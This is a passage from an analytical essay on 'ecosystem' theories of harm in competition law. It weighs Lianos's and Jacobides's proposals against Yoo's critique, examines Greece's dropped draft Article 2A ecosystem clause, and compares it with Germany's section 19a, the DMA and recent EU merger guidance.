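| Coercion | Bargaining with someone who has no reasonable alternative | No |
| Social exchange | One partner depending more than the other on what they create together | No |
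| Panopticon | A position in the network that reveals valuable information | No |
| Architectural | The ability to shape how an industry fits together | No |

Competition authorities already know how to look for market power and bottlenecks. The last three types come closest to what is new in the ecosystem argument, but Lianos lists no measure for any of them. In this he largely concedes Yoo's point about vagueness. A court might not need a number if it had good qualitative evidence, but it would still need to know what to look for.

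### *American Express* and the need to define a market

In the same slides, Lianos says it is "Not necessary" for an authority to define markets, because it should focus on power or anticompetitive effects. This is a defensible proposal for new legislation, but it does not describe the present law on abuse. In *Mastercard* (2012), the EU's General Court called market definition a necessary precondition for judging an abuse.

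Lianos cites the same court's 2022 judgment in *Google Android*, where the judges accepted that an authority may have to study competition in a digital ecosystem at several levels, including pressure from other ecosystems. But they still referred to the "relevant markets that make up that ecosystem", so their reasoning supports an analysis that looks across relevant markets but still relies on them.

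Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, made a milder suggestion at the February conference, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. He would begin with the source of a firm's power and how long it is likely to last, instead of defining markets mechanically. An authority could follow this advice and still define a market before reaching a decision.

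The US Supreme Court's decision in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) shows why it matters whose gains and losses an authority counts. American Express barred shops from steering customers towards cards with lower merchant fees. The Court treated shops and cardholders as two sides of a single market and required proof of net harm across both. Suppose the ban cost shops $100 million a year and gave cardholders benefits worth $110 million. An authority that looked only at shops would find harm, but if it had to count both sides, it would find a net gain of $10 million and its case would fail.

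Lianos reads the decision as focused on competition between ecosystems. On his reading, the majority combined the two sides partly because they are complementary. He contrasts this with Justice Breyer's dissent, which argued that services to shops and services to cardholders are complements, like petrol and tyres, and belong in separate markets.

*American Express* is awkward for Lianos because complementarity, his reason for looking beyond single markets, helped the platform win. If an authority adds up effects across a whole ecosystem, users' gains can cancel out developers' losses. The decision also makes it hard to skip market definition under US law, since the majority wrote that courts must define the market before they can assess market power in cases about vertical restraints (restrictions between firms at different levels of supply).

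Lianos's solution is to separate three kinds of competition. In video games, for example, console makers compete with each other, games for the same console compete with each other, and a console maker competes with game studios over how to share the revenue. An authority could then find harm to the studios even if the console makers competed fiercely with each other. This would avoid the result in *American Express*, as long as the authority did not let players' gains excuse the studios' losses. The argument that competition law should pursue several goals already faces the same problem of balancing gains against losses.

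He also cites two later US cases that help complainants. In the government's case over Google's advertising technology, the court held that one side of a platform can be a separate market if specialist firms can survive by serving only that side. In *Epic Games v. Google* (2025), an appeals court treated Google's conduct towards "many different brands within the Android ecosystem" as the crux of the case. But both cases relied on defined markets, so they are at least as useful to Yoo, who thinks existing doctrine is adequate.

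### Success and investment

A platform can become central because it shut out rivals or because it built something better, and we cannot tell which from its size. Yoo argues that basing liability on centrality therefore risks treating a cause as an effect, and would discourage investment. Suppose a new operating system costs €100 million to develop and has a one-in-five chance of earning €600 million. Expected earnings are €120 million, so the project is worth trying. If a successful developer then faced €150 million in liability, expected earnings would fall to €90 million and the developer would drop the project.

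Yoo's objection is only partly fair to Jacobides and Lianos, whose proposal, like existing EU law, requires proof of abuse as well as power. It is more convincing when the alleged abuse is that the platform keeps too much of the value it creates with others, because that is hard to distinguish from a reward for success.

His investment argument also applies to the platform's partners. Suppose a game costs €10 million to make and has a one-in-four chance of earning €50 million. If the platform takes 15 percent, the studio would receive about €10.6 million on average and would make the game. If the platform takes 30 percent, the studio would receive only €8.75 million on average and would not make it. Whether a limit on the platform's share would increase or reduce innovation overall is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between ecosystems.

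Yoo also warns against forcing platforms to open up, because unhappy developers are natural allies for anyone building a rival platform, and guaranteed access removes their reason to help. He accepts that access rules might make sense where a rival platform is not feasible. It is unclear whether a rival to Android, his main example, is feasible. Samsung gave up on Tizen as a rival phone system, and Huawei needed more than a decade to launch its own. Yoo suggests that Google may have succeeded by solving difficult problems. But the same history suggests that entry is very hard, which by his own reasoning strengthens the case for access.

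Defendants can also rely on the concept of an ecosystem. Google's contracts restricted phone makers from selling devices with incompatible versions of Android, and Google defended this as protection for the Android ecosystem. Lianos notes that the General Court found it implausible, given Android's rapid growth, that fragmentation had continued to threaten its survival. A vague definition of an ecosystem would make such defences as hard to test as the claims against defendants.

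Lianos and colleagues take a middle position on private control. They reject what they call "natural order rhetoric", which treats a platform's own rules as given and superior to regulation. They also find a pure "power rhetoric" too simple, because ecosystems need private rules to function and create value. They want policymakers to compare what private and public rules can each achieve. This partly meets Yoo's concern about investment, since a platform could keep the rules that make its ecosystem work. But it is advice on designing institutions, and a firm could not use it to tell which of its rules were lawful.

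Both sides treat the theory as unfinished. The journal's summary of Yoo's article warns against "premature regulatory intervention", and Yoo himself writes that supporters must answer his questions before anyone can seriously consider their approach. Garces, Kozlova Guglielmi and Reilly, in *Ecosystem Theories of Harm in Merger Enforcement*, see a risk of overenforcement while such questions remain unresolved. Lianos wrote in *Ecosystems and Competition Law* (2024) that a theory was "still in the making". He and Jacobides nevertheless wanted lawmakers to act while research continued, and they asked authorities to compare the effects of intervening with those of doing nothing. The two sides disagree about whether, in the meantime, penalising a good platform would do more harm than leaving a harmful one alone.

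### Drawing the boundary

A court cannot judge who has power over an ecosystem if nobody can say where it ends. Lianos and Jacobides listed ecosystem boundaries among the open questions in their OECD note. Stylianou and Carballa-Smichowski have since proposed several ways to produce a formal "ecosystem definition", which they say in ProMarket no authority or court has attempted.

Both spoke about how to measure ecosystem power on a 2021 panel of the Hellenic Competition Commission, which Lianos then led. But they disagree with him about market definition. They do not consider it obsolete, and they want authorities to have an equally rigorous way of setting boundaries when an ecosystem is the better unit to study.

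Their example with the most data comes from earlier work by Carballa-Smichowski and others on online platforms in twenty European countries in 2020. The researchers counted visits that reached one platform through a link on another, leaving out search results and advertisements. They kept a connection only if it supplied at least 10 percent of the receiving platform's referral visits. An algorithm then grouped the most densely connected platforms. One group was an online tourism ecosystem centred on the hotel-comparison site Trivago.

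This shows that researchers can draw a boundary from data, but the result depends on their choices. Suppose a booking site gets 40 percent of its referral visits from Trivago and 9 percent from a review site. A 10 percent cut-off would count only the Trivago connection, while an 8 percent cut-off would count both. The researchers set their cut-off where the data seemed to separate meaningful connections from noise, which is sensible, but a company facing a large fine would dispute it. Market definition involves similar judgements, though courts have decades of practice in making them.

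A more serious limitation is that the researchers mapped only platforms and left out other complementors, such as individual hotels and app developers, whose dependence is central to Lianos's argument. Heavy traffic between two sites also does not show that one has power over the other. In the smartphone case, the method might show that the company's app store and a payment service belong to the same ecosystem, but not whether developers could refuse to pay a higher commission.

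Another of Stylianou and Carballa-Smichowski's methods, "snowball selection", can start from a single product and add its inputs and complements in waves. If the starting product is Android, the first wave includes phones, apps and payment services, and the second adds content producers and advertisers. To limit the list, they include only products that consumers deal with directly, assuming that competition law puts consumer welfare first. This excludes the delivery networks that carry content to people's phones, but those networks would be included if an authority counted app developers as the relevant consumers. The authority would therefore have to decide whom the law protects before it could determine the ecosystem's size.

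## The Greek ecosystem clause and the use of ecosystem reasoning in policy

In 2021 Greece considered banning the abuse of power over an ecosystem, although there was not yet a settled way to define an ecosystem's boundaries. According to *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2021* (Tzifa, 2022), a legislative committee had been revising the Greek Competition Act since early 2020, partly to carry out an EU directive that strengthens national competition authorities. Lianos chaired the committee while leading the authority that would enforce the new rules. The government opened the draft to a two-week consultation on 6 August 2021.

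### What the clause would have banned

The draft added an Article 2A to the Act, which banned the abuse of power in an ecosystem "of structural importance for competition". According to *Special competition rules on digital ecosystems* (2021), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, the draft defined an ecosystem as either a network of linked and largely interdependent activities that different firms carry out for the same group of users, or a platform that connects such activities. It defined a platform as either an intermediary between its users or an infrastructure for developing and supplying interdependent products. A hotel-booking site fits the first description, and a phone's operating system fits the second.

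These definitions were looser than the one Lianos and his colleagues later proposed, because they did not require partners to adapt their products to each other. Even a shopping centre might qualify, since its shops serve the same customers and benefit from each other's visitors. The test of structural importance was therefore the main limit on the clause's scope.

Under that test, the authority would consider the ecosystem's economic strength, market share or income relative to one or more sectors of the Greek economy. It would also consider the ecosystem's access to important resources, such as sensitive data and businesses that rely on it to reach customers, and how much other firms needed it to buy or sell in Greece. The last two factors were its whole business model and any well-supported justification for the practices under investigation. The justification seems out of place, since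 a good reason for a practice does not make the ecosystem less important.

None of these factors required dominance. DLA Piper describes the forbidden conduct only as an abuse of power and notes that the bill, unlike the DMA, did not list prohibitions in advance. The Hellenic Competition Commission's OECD note *Competition Enforcement and Regulatory Alternatives* (May 2021) adopts the burden of proof that Jacobides and Lianos had proposed, including proof of an abuse. It still refers to a "central position" in an ecosystem of "paramount importance", the two conditions that Yoo discusses. The August draft replaced both phrases, but its term "structural importance" is hardly more exact.

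Under the one firm numerical threshold in the draft, an ecosystem had no structural importance if the market contained at least four independent ecosystems that were viable alternatives for users. DLA Piper thinks the drafters wanted to give firms some certainty, but warns that the number might seem arbitrary, and the government's impact assessment did not explain it.

### Booking sites in Greek tourism

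Business Daily's *The crucial battle over supervision of ecosystems* uses Airbnb, Booking.com and Expedia to explain the purpose of the clause. Tourism contributes about a quarter of Greek GDP, and these platforms affect how hotels, landlords and the platforms themselves share the revenue. They can do so even if none is dominant in a particular market or meets the DMA's gatekeeper criteria.

Suppose three sites handle 35, 30 and 25 percent of online hotel bookings in Greece. *Greece* (Androulakakis and Patsalia, 2023) lists a share above 40 or 50 percent as one of the factors the Greek authority considers in assessing dominance. The authority would probably not find any of these sites dominant on its own. Under Article 2A, it could still investigate the site with 30 percent for imposing abusive terms on hotels, citing the importance of tourism, the hotels' reliance on the site and the site's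 data about travellers.

The four-ecosystem exception might then decide the case. If the smaller site were a viable alternative, and the count included the site under investigation, there would be four ecosystems and the clause would cover none of them. If the smaller site were not a viable alternative, there would be three and the clause could cover them all. Hotels would depend on the 30 percent site just as much either way.

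The result might also depend on whose alternatives the authority counted. A traveller can easily switch to the smaller site, but a hotel could not expect that site to replace 30 percent of its bookings. To count alternatives, the authority would also have to decide which services users treat as substitutes, which is very close to defining a market. That difficulty often makes dominance hard to prove, and it would remain even though the clause removed the requirement of dominance.

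Two later EU decisions weakened the case for using such a clause against Booking.com. In September 2023, the European Commission blocked Booking's parent company from buying the flight-booking business eTraveli, concluding that Booking was already dominant among online hotel agencies in Europe. In May 2024, the EU designated Booking.com as a gatekeeper, as PYMNTS reported. Neither decision helps landlords who depend on Airbnb or hotels that depend on Expedia, so the clause could still have given them some protection.

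### How the clause fell

Some Greek publications linked the clause to a dispute over the powers of other regulators, including the telecoms regulator, EETT. Lianos replied on Twitter that the clause had nothing to do with those regulators' responsibilities. It would let his authority act against platforms that had power in an ecosystem of several activities but no dominant position in a specific market. He added that the text put to consultation in August left EETT's powers in place, that the clause had been before the drafting committee since August 2020, and that market participants had discussed it extensively.

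The telecoms dispute seems to have concerned a separate proposal. In December 2021, the European consumer organisation BEUC and two of its Greek members urged the development minister to send the bill to parliament. In their letter, ΕΚΠΟΙΖΩ's *Νομοσχέδιο ‘Εκσυγχρονισμός του Δικαίου Ανταγωνισμού για την Ψηφιακή Εποχή’* (2021), they complain that a few companies dominate digital markets and that Greek mobile prices are among the highest in Europe. They ask for the competition authority to have full power to intervene in telecoms. The letter does not mention the ecosystem clause, so it is evidence of support for the bill but not for Article 2A in particular. According to Business Daily, the Greek tourism confederation, SETE, did support the clause. This is unsurprising, since many tourism businesses depend on the platforms the clause was meant to reach.

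DLA Piper criticized the bill without mentioning Lianos. The firm thought the open-ended rules were broadly consistent with existing competition law and welcomed their flexibility, which would let the authority consider the benefits of a platform's business model. But it thought the rules would reduce legal certainty, and it doubted how effective the clause would be in a small country once the DMA applied.

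Business Daily then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the development ministry had deleted the clause before sending the bill to parliament. The clause does not appear in the enacted law, Law 4886/2022 of January 2022. The consolidated Competition Act, *Προστασία του ελεύθερου ανταγωνισμού* (2011), has a new Article 1A, which bans inviting a competitor to collude, but no Article 2A. Article 2 still applies only to firms with a dominant position. EETT also kept its role. Euro2day's *Competition Commission* describes it as still applying the Act to telecoms and postal services in July 2026.

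Business Daily does not report any reason from the ministry for deleting the clause. The quarrel over telecoms may have contributed, or ministers may have preferred to wait for the DMA, but there is no good evidence for either explanation. The deletion is therefore weak evidence about whether lawmakers rejected the idea of ecosystem power.

Another of the committee's proposals, the no-action letter, did become law. It lets the authority's president approve conduct in the public interest, which gives a limited place in the statute to Lianos's argument that competition law should pursue several goals. Karagiannis (2024), in *The Modernisation of Greek Competition Law*, points out that such a letter binds neither the authority nor the courts. A company that relies on one is therefore less secure than it may appear.

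### Competition law or regulation?

The clause is a good test of the charge that Lianos's approach would turn competition authorities into regulators. A standard for judging this comes from his own authority's OECD note, which describes economic regulation as acting in advance, requiring continuous monitoring and often controlling monopoly prices. By contrast, it describes competition law as applying across all sectors, acting after the conduct has occurred and relying mostly on the deterrent effect of penalties.

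By this standard, Article 2A was competition law in form, because the authority had to prove an abuse after the event. Greek law already gave the authority a more intrusive power. Under Article 11 of the Act, it could investigate a whole sector and impose measures, even if no firm had broken the law, when effective competition was missing and the ordinary rules could not create it. Lianos had revived this power for newspaper distribution and construction, so it is hard to argue that the ecosystem clause would have introduced regulation into a purely punitive system.

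The objection is stronger when we consider what the authority might order. If a booking site banned hotels from offering lower prices elsewhere, the authority could prohibit the ban and leave the parties to negotiate. But if the alleged abuse was a 20 percent commission, the authority would be regulating prices, because it would have to decide whether 15 or 18 percent was acceptable and then check whether the site had replaced the lost income with another fee. The existing ban on unfair prices raises the same problem, but it applies only to dominant firms, and the clause would have extended it to many more.

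Germany and the EU took other approaches to powerful platforms. Section 19a of the German competition act, in force since January 2021, lets the competition authority designate a company as having "paramount significance for competition across markets" and then prohibit it from engaging in practices listed in the statute, such as favouring its own services. The DMA goes further, because its duties apply to a gatekeeper without a separate order for each practice.

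| | Greek draft Article 2A | German section 19a | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Firms with power in a structurally important ecosystem | Firms designated by the national authority | Gatekeepers designated by the Commission, mainly on the basis of size |
| What is forbidden? | Abuse of power | Listed practices, once the authority prohibits them | Listed practices, from six months after designation |
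| Can the firm justify its conduct? | Yes | Yes, but it must prove the justification | Only on very narrow grounds |

A company can learn that section 19a applies to it before the authority orders it to change anything. Article 2A, as DLA Piper describes it, was a direct prohibition like the ban on abuse of dominance. A firm might therefore have learned that its ecosystem was structurally important in the same decision that punished it. This is a disadvantage of the Greek draft, though a designation step and a list of practices could have fixed it.

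German experience also suggests that courts can work with broad measures of power, as the Federal Court of Justice upheld the section 19a designations of Amazon in 2024 and Apple in 2025. Those judgments don't prove that a ban on "abuse of power" would have been equally workable, because section 19a is much more specific about conduct.

Lianos saw a benefit in this variety. In a July 2021 interview with Competition Policy International, he compared the EU to a federal system in which national authorities should experiment, citing section 19a and the Greek proposal as examples. He also mentioned French and Belgian rules on economic dependence, which protect a business that cannot realistically replace a trading partner. These rules could help a hotel without any theory of ecosystems, although the authority would have to examine the hotel's dependence on a particular platform.

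EU law leaves room for such experiments because member states may apply stricter rules than Article 102 to a firm acting alone. However, a platform could then face different obligations in each country, and EU lawmakers adopted the DMA partly to prevent this. The DMA preserves some national competition rules but bars national governments from imposing extra duties on gatekeepers for the purpose of making markets fair and contestable. The Greek clause would have been easiest to reconcile with the DMA when applied to companies that were not gatekeepers, as Lianos intended to do in tourism.

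### Evidence of influence

The Greek draft is the clearest example of Lianos's influence on a legislative proposal, because he chaired the committee that drafted it. The authority's OECD note cites his paper with Jacobides, but he was leading the authority at the time, so the citation is not an independent endorsement.

His influence on Germany is much more doubtful. The factors in the Greek draft closely resemble those in section 19a, which also include access to data and other firms' access to markets. But the German economics ministry published a draft of its law in January 2020, before Lianos's committee received the Greek clause. German law may well have influenced the Greek proposal.

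In his slides *Competition Law for the Digital Era*, Lianos discusses "intermediation power" using an earlier report on modernising the law on abuse of market power, and takes "strategic market status" from a 2019 report for the British government. Britain later put strategic market status into law. Lianos was developing ideas that other experts and governments were also pursuing, so later laws that resemble his proposals cannot simply be credited to him.

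The same slides list him as academic director of the digital economy project and report at the BRICS Competition Law and Policy Centre, which works on competition policy in Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and other emerging economies. He told Competition Policy International that he had contributed to this work as an academic before taking the Greek post. Tzifa reports that, while he was in office, he directed a study of computational tools for competition enforcement, which outside experts for the Greek authority wrote with a team from the BRICS centre. This is good evidence that he helped shape the research, but it does not show whether any BRICS government changed its law as a result.

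In July 2025, Lianos presented his argument at a conference on competition and consumer protection held by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. In his keynote, *Towards a new “agile competition law” paradigm*, Lianos (2025) calls for "bespoke competition tools" that can adapt more quickly than traditional enforcement. One example is a sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies try out new practices. The published version states that the views are his own, and the keynote is not evidence that UNCTAD's members adopted his programme.

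In the keynote, Lianos also develops his answer to critics who doubt that an authority can pursue several goals. He argues that debates about maximising goals leave out differences between countries' institutions. He suggests that countries could keep different goals but agree on what their legal concepts mean, so that authorities can understand each other's decisions. This might make cooperation easier, but a company still would not know from it how one authority would weigh the interests in its case.

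His South African example is more helpful on that point. Guidelines from 2024 let companies defend a merger that cuts jobs by showing that it will lower prices, but the companies must also prove that the lower costs depend on the job cuts. Suppose a merger would eliminate 200 jobs and reduce prices by 3 percent, but the companies could achieve the same savings by sharing warehouses. Their defence would fail without anyone having to decide how many jobs a 3 percent price cut is worth. If the job cuts were necessary, the authority would still have to weigh them against the lower prices.

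Lianos also concedes in the keynote that EU enforcement still depends heavily on harm to consumers. Apple's abusive restrictions on music-streaming services arose between Apple and businesses that used its platform, but the Commission based its finding on harm to iPhone and iPad users, including higher subscription prices. Lianos leaves open whether the law should protect competition at each level separately, which a developer or hotel would need if consumers were unharmed.

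### Ecosystems in EU market definition and merger control

The Commission's 2024 notice on market definition brings ecosystems into ordinary competition analysis. It lets the Commission treat some digital ecosystems like aftermarkets, the comparison that Jacobides and Lianos drew from the *Kodak* case. The notice therefore resembles part of Lianos's argument, but this is weak evidence that he influenced it. Jacobides and Lianos wanted authorities to look for power at the ecosystem level, whereas the Commission uses the comparison in the notice to help define markets. Lianos also complained in his keynote that the notice omits labour markets.

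The Booking/eTraveli decision is closer to Lianos's way of thinking. The merger mainly combined sellers of complementary products, hotels and flights, rather than sellers of the same product. The Commission was concerned that people buying flights would go on to book hotels through Booking, making it harder for rival hotel sites to attract customers. Booking proposed showing flight customers some competing hotel offers, but the Commission found this insufficient and blocked the deal. Booking challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

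The Commission considered how customers move across an ecosystem, but it still relied on a dominant position in a defined market for online hotel agencies. Its decision therefore reflects a concern about connected products similar to Lianos's, without adopting his proposal to find power outside a single market. It is not evidence that he influenced the Commission.

Scholars at Utrecht University have tried to make such merger theories more precise by distinguishing the direct benefits of combining products from the harm that may follow. In Booking's case, travellers might save time by arranging flights and hotels together, but rival hotel sites might lose so many customers that they could no longer compete effectively. The harm to rivals is harder to predict because it depends on how travellers and rivals respond.

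They also consider harm to competition between two ecosystems that offer different combinations of products. A merger could remove that competition even if few of the ecosystems' individual products were direct substitutes. An authority that compared the products one by one might miss the harm.

The Utrecht scholars suggest replicability, openness and competition on the merits as possible limits on ecosystem theories. For Booking, an authority might ask whether rival hotel sites could offer a similar package by working with another flight seller, and whether they could still reach eTraveli's customers after the merger. It might also ask whether Booking would gain customers because its service was better or because it controlled their path from flights to hotels. These questions would give companies something specific to dispute, and they partly answer Yoo's complaint that ecosystem power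 is too vague. Answering them would still require judgement, since a rival might be able to copy a package only after several years and at great expense.

The EU's draft merger guidelines of 30 April 2026 make ecosystem reasoning more explicit. EY's *The draft of the new EU Merger Guidelines* (2026) explains that they treat "entrenchment" as a separate theory of harm. A merger can entrench a dominant firm if it makes entry or expansion harder for rivals, for example by giving the firm important data, infrastructure or access to customers. The Commission would assess the firm's power in the context of its ecosystem, but the risk arises mainly when one of the merging companies is already dominant in a core or closely related market.

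The draft also discusses harm to workers, which Lianos had wanted EU policy to take more seriously. It explains that a merger can reduce wages when workers have few other employers. But the 2023 US merger guidelines had already dealt with labour markets, as Lianos noted in the keynote, so the Commission had another obvious model. EY's summary does not mention Lianos, and the similarity alone does not show that he influenced the text.

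The European Commission's 2026 guidelines on abuse still require dominance, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, so the Commission has not extended the law in the way Greece considered. EY expects the merger guidelines to influence national authorities, including the Greek one, which usually follow EU guidance. Greek officials may therefore use ecosystem reasoning to assess a booking site's next acquisition, but they would still need to prove dominance before punishing the site for abusing its power over hotels.
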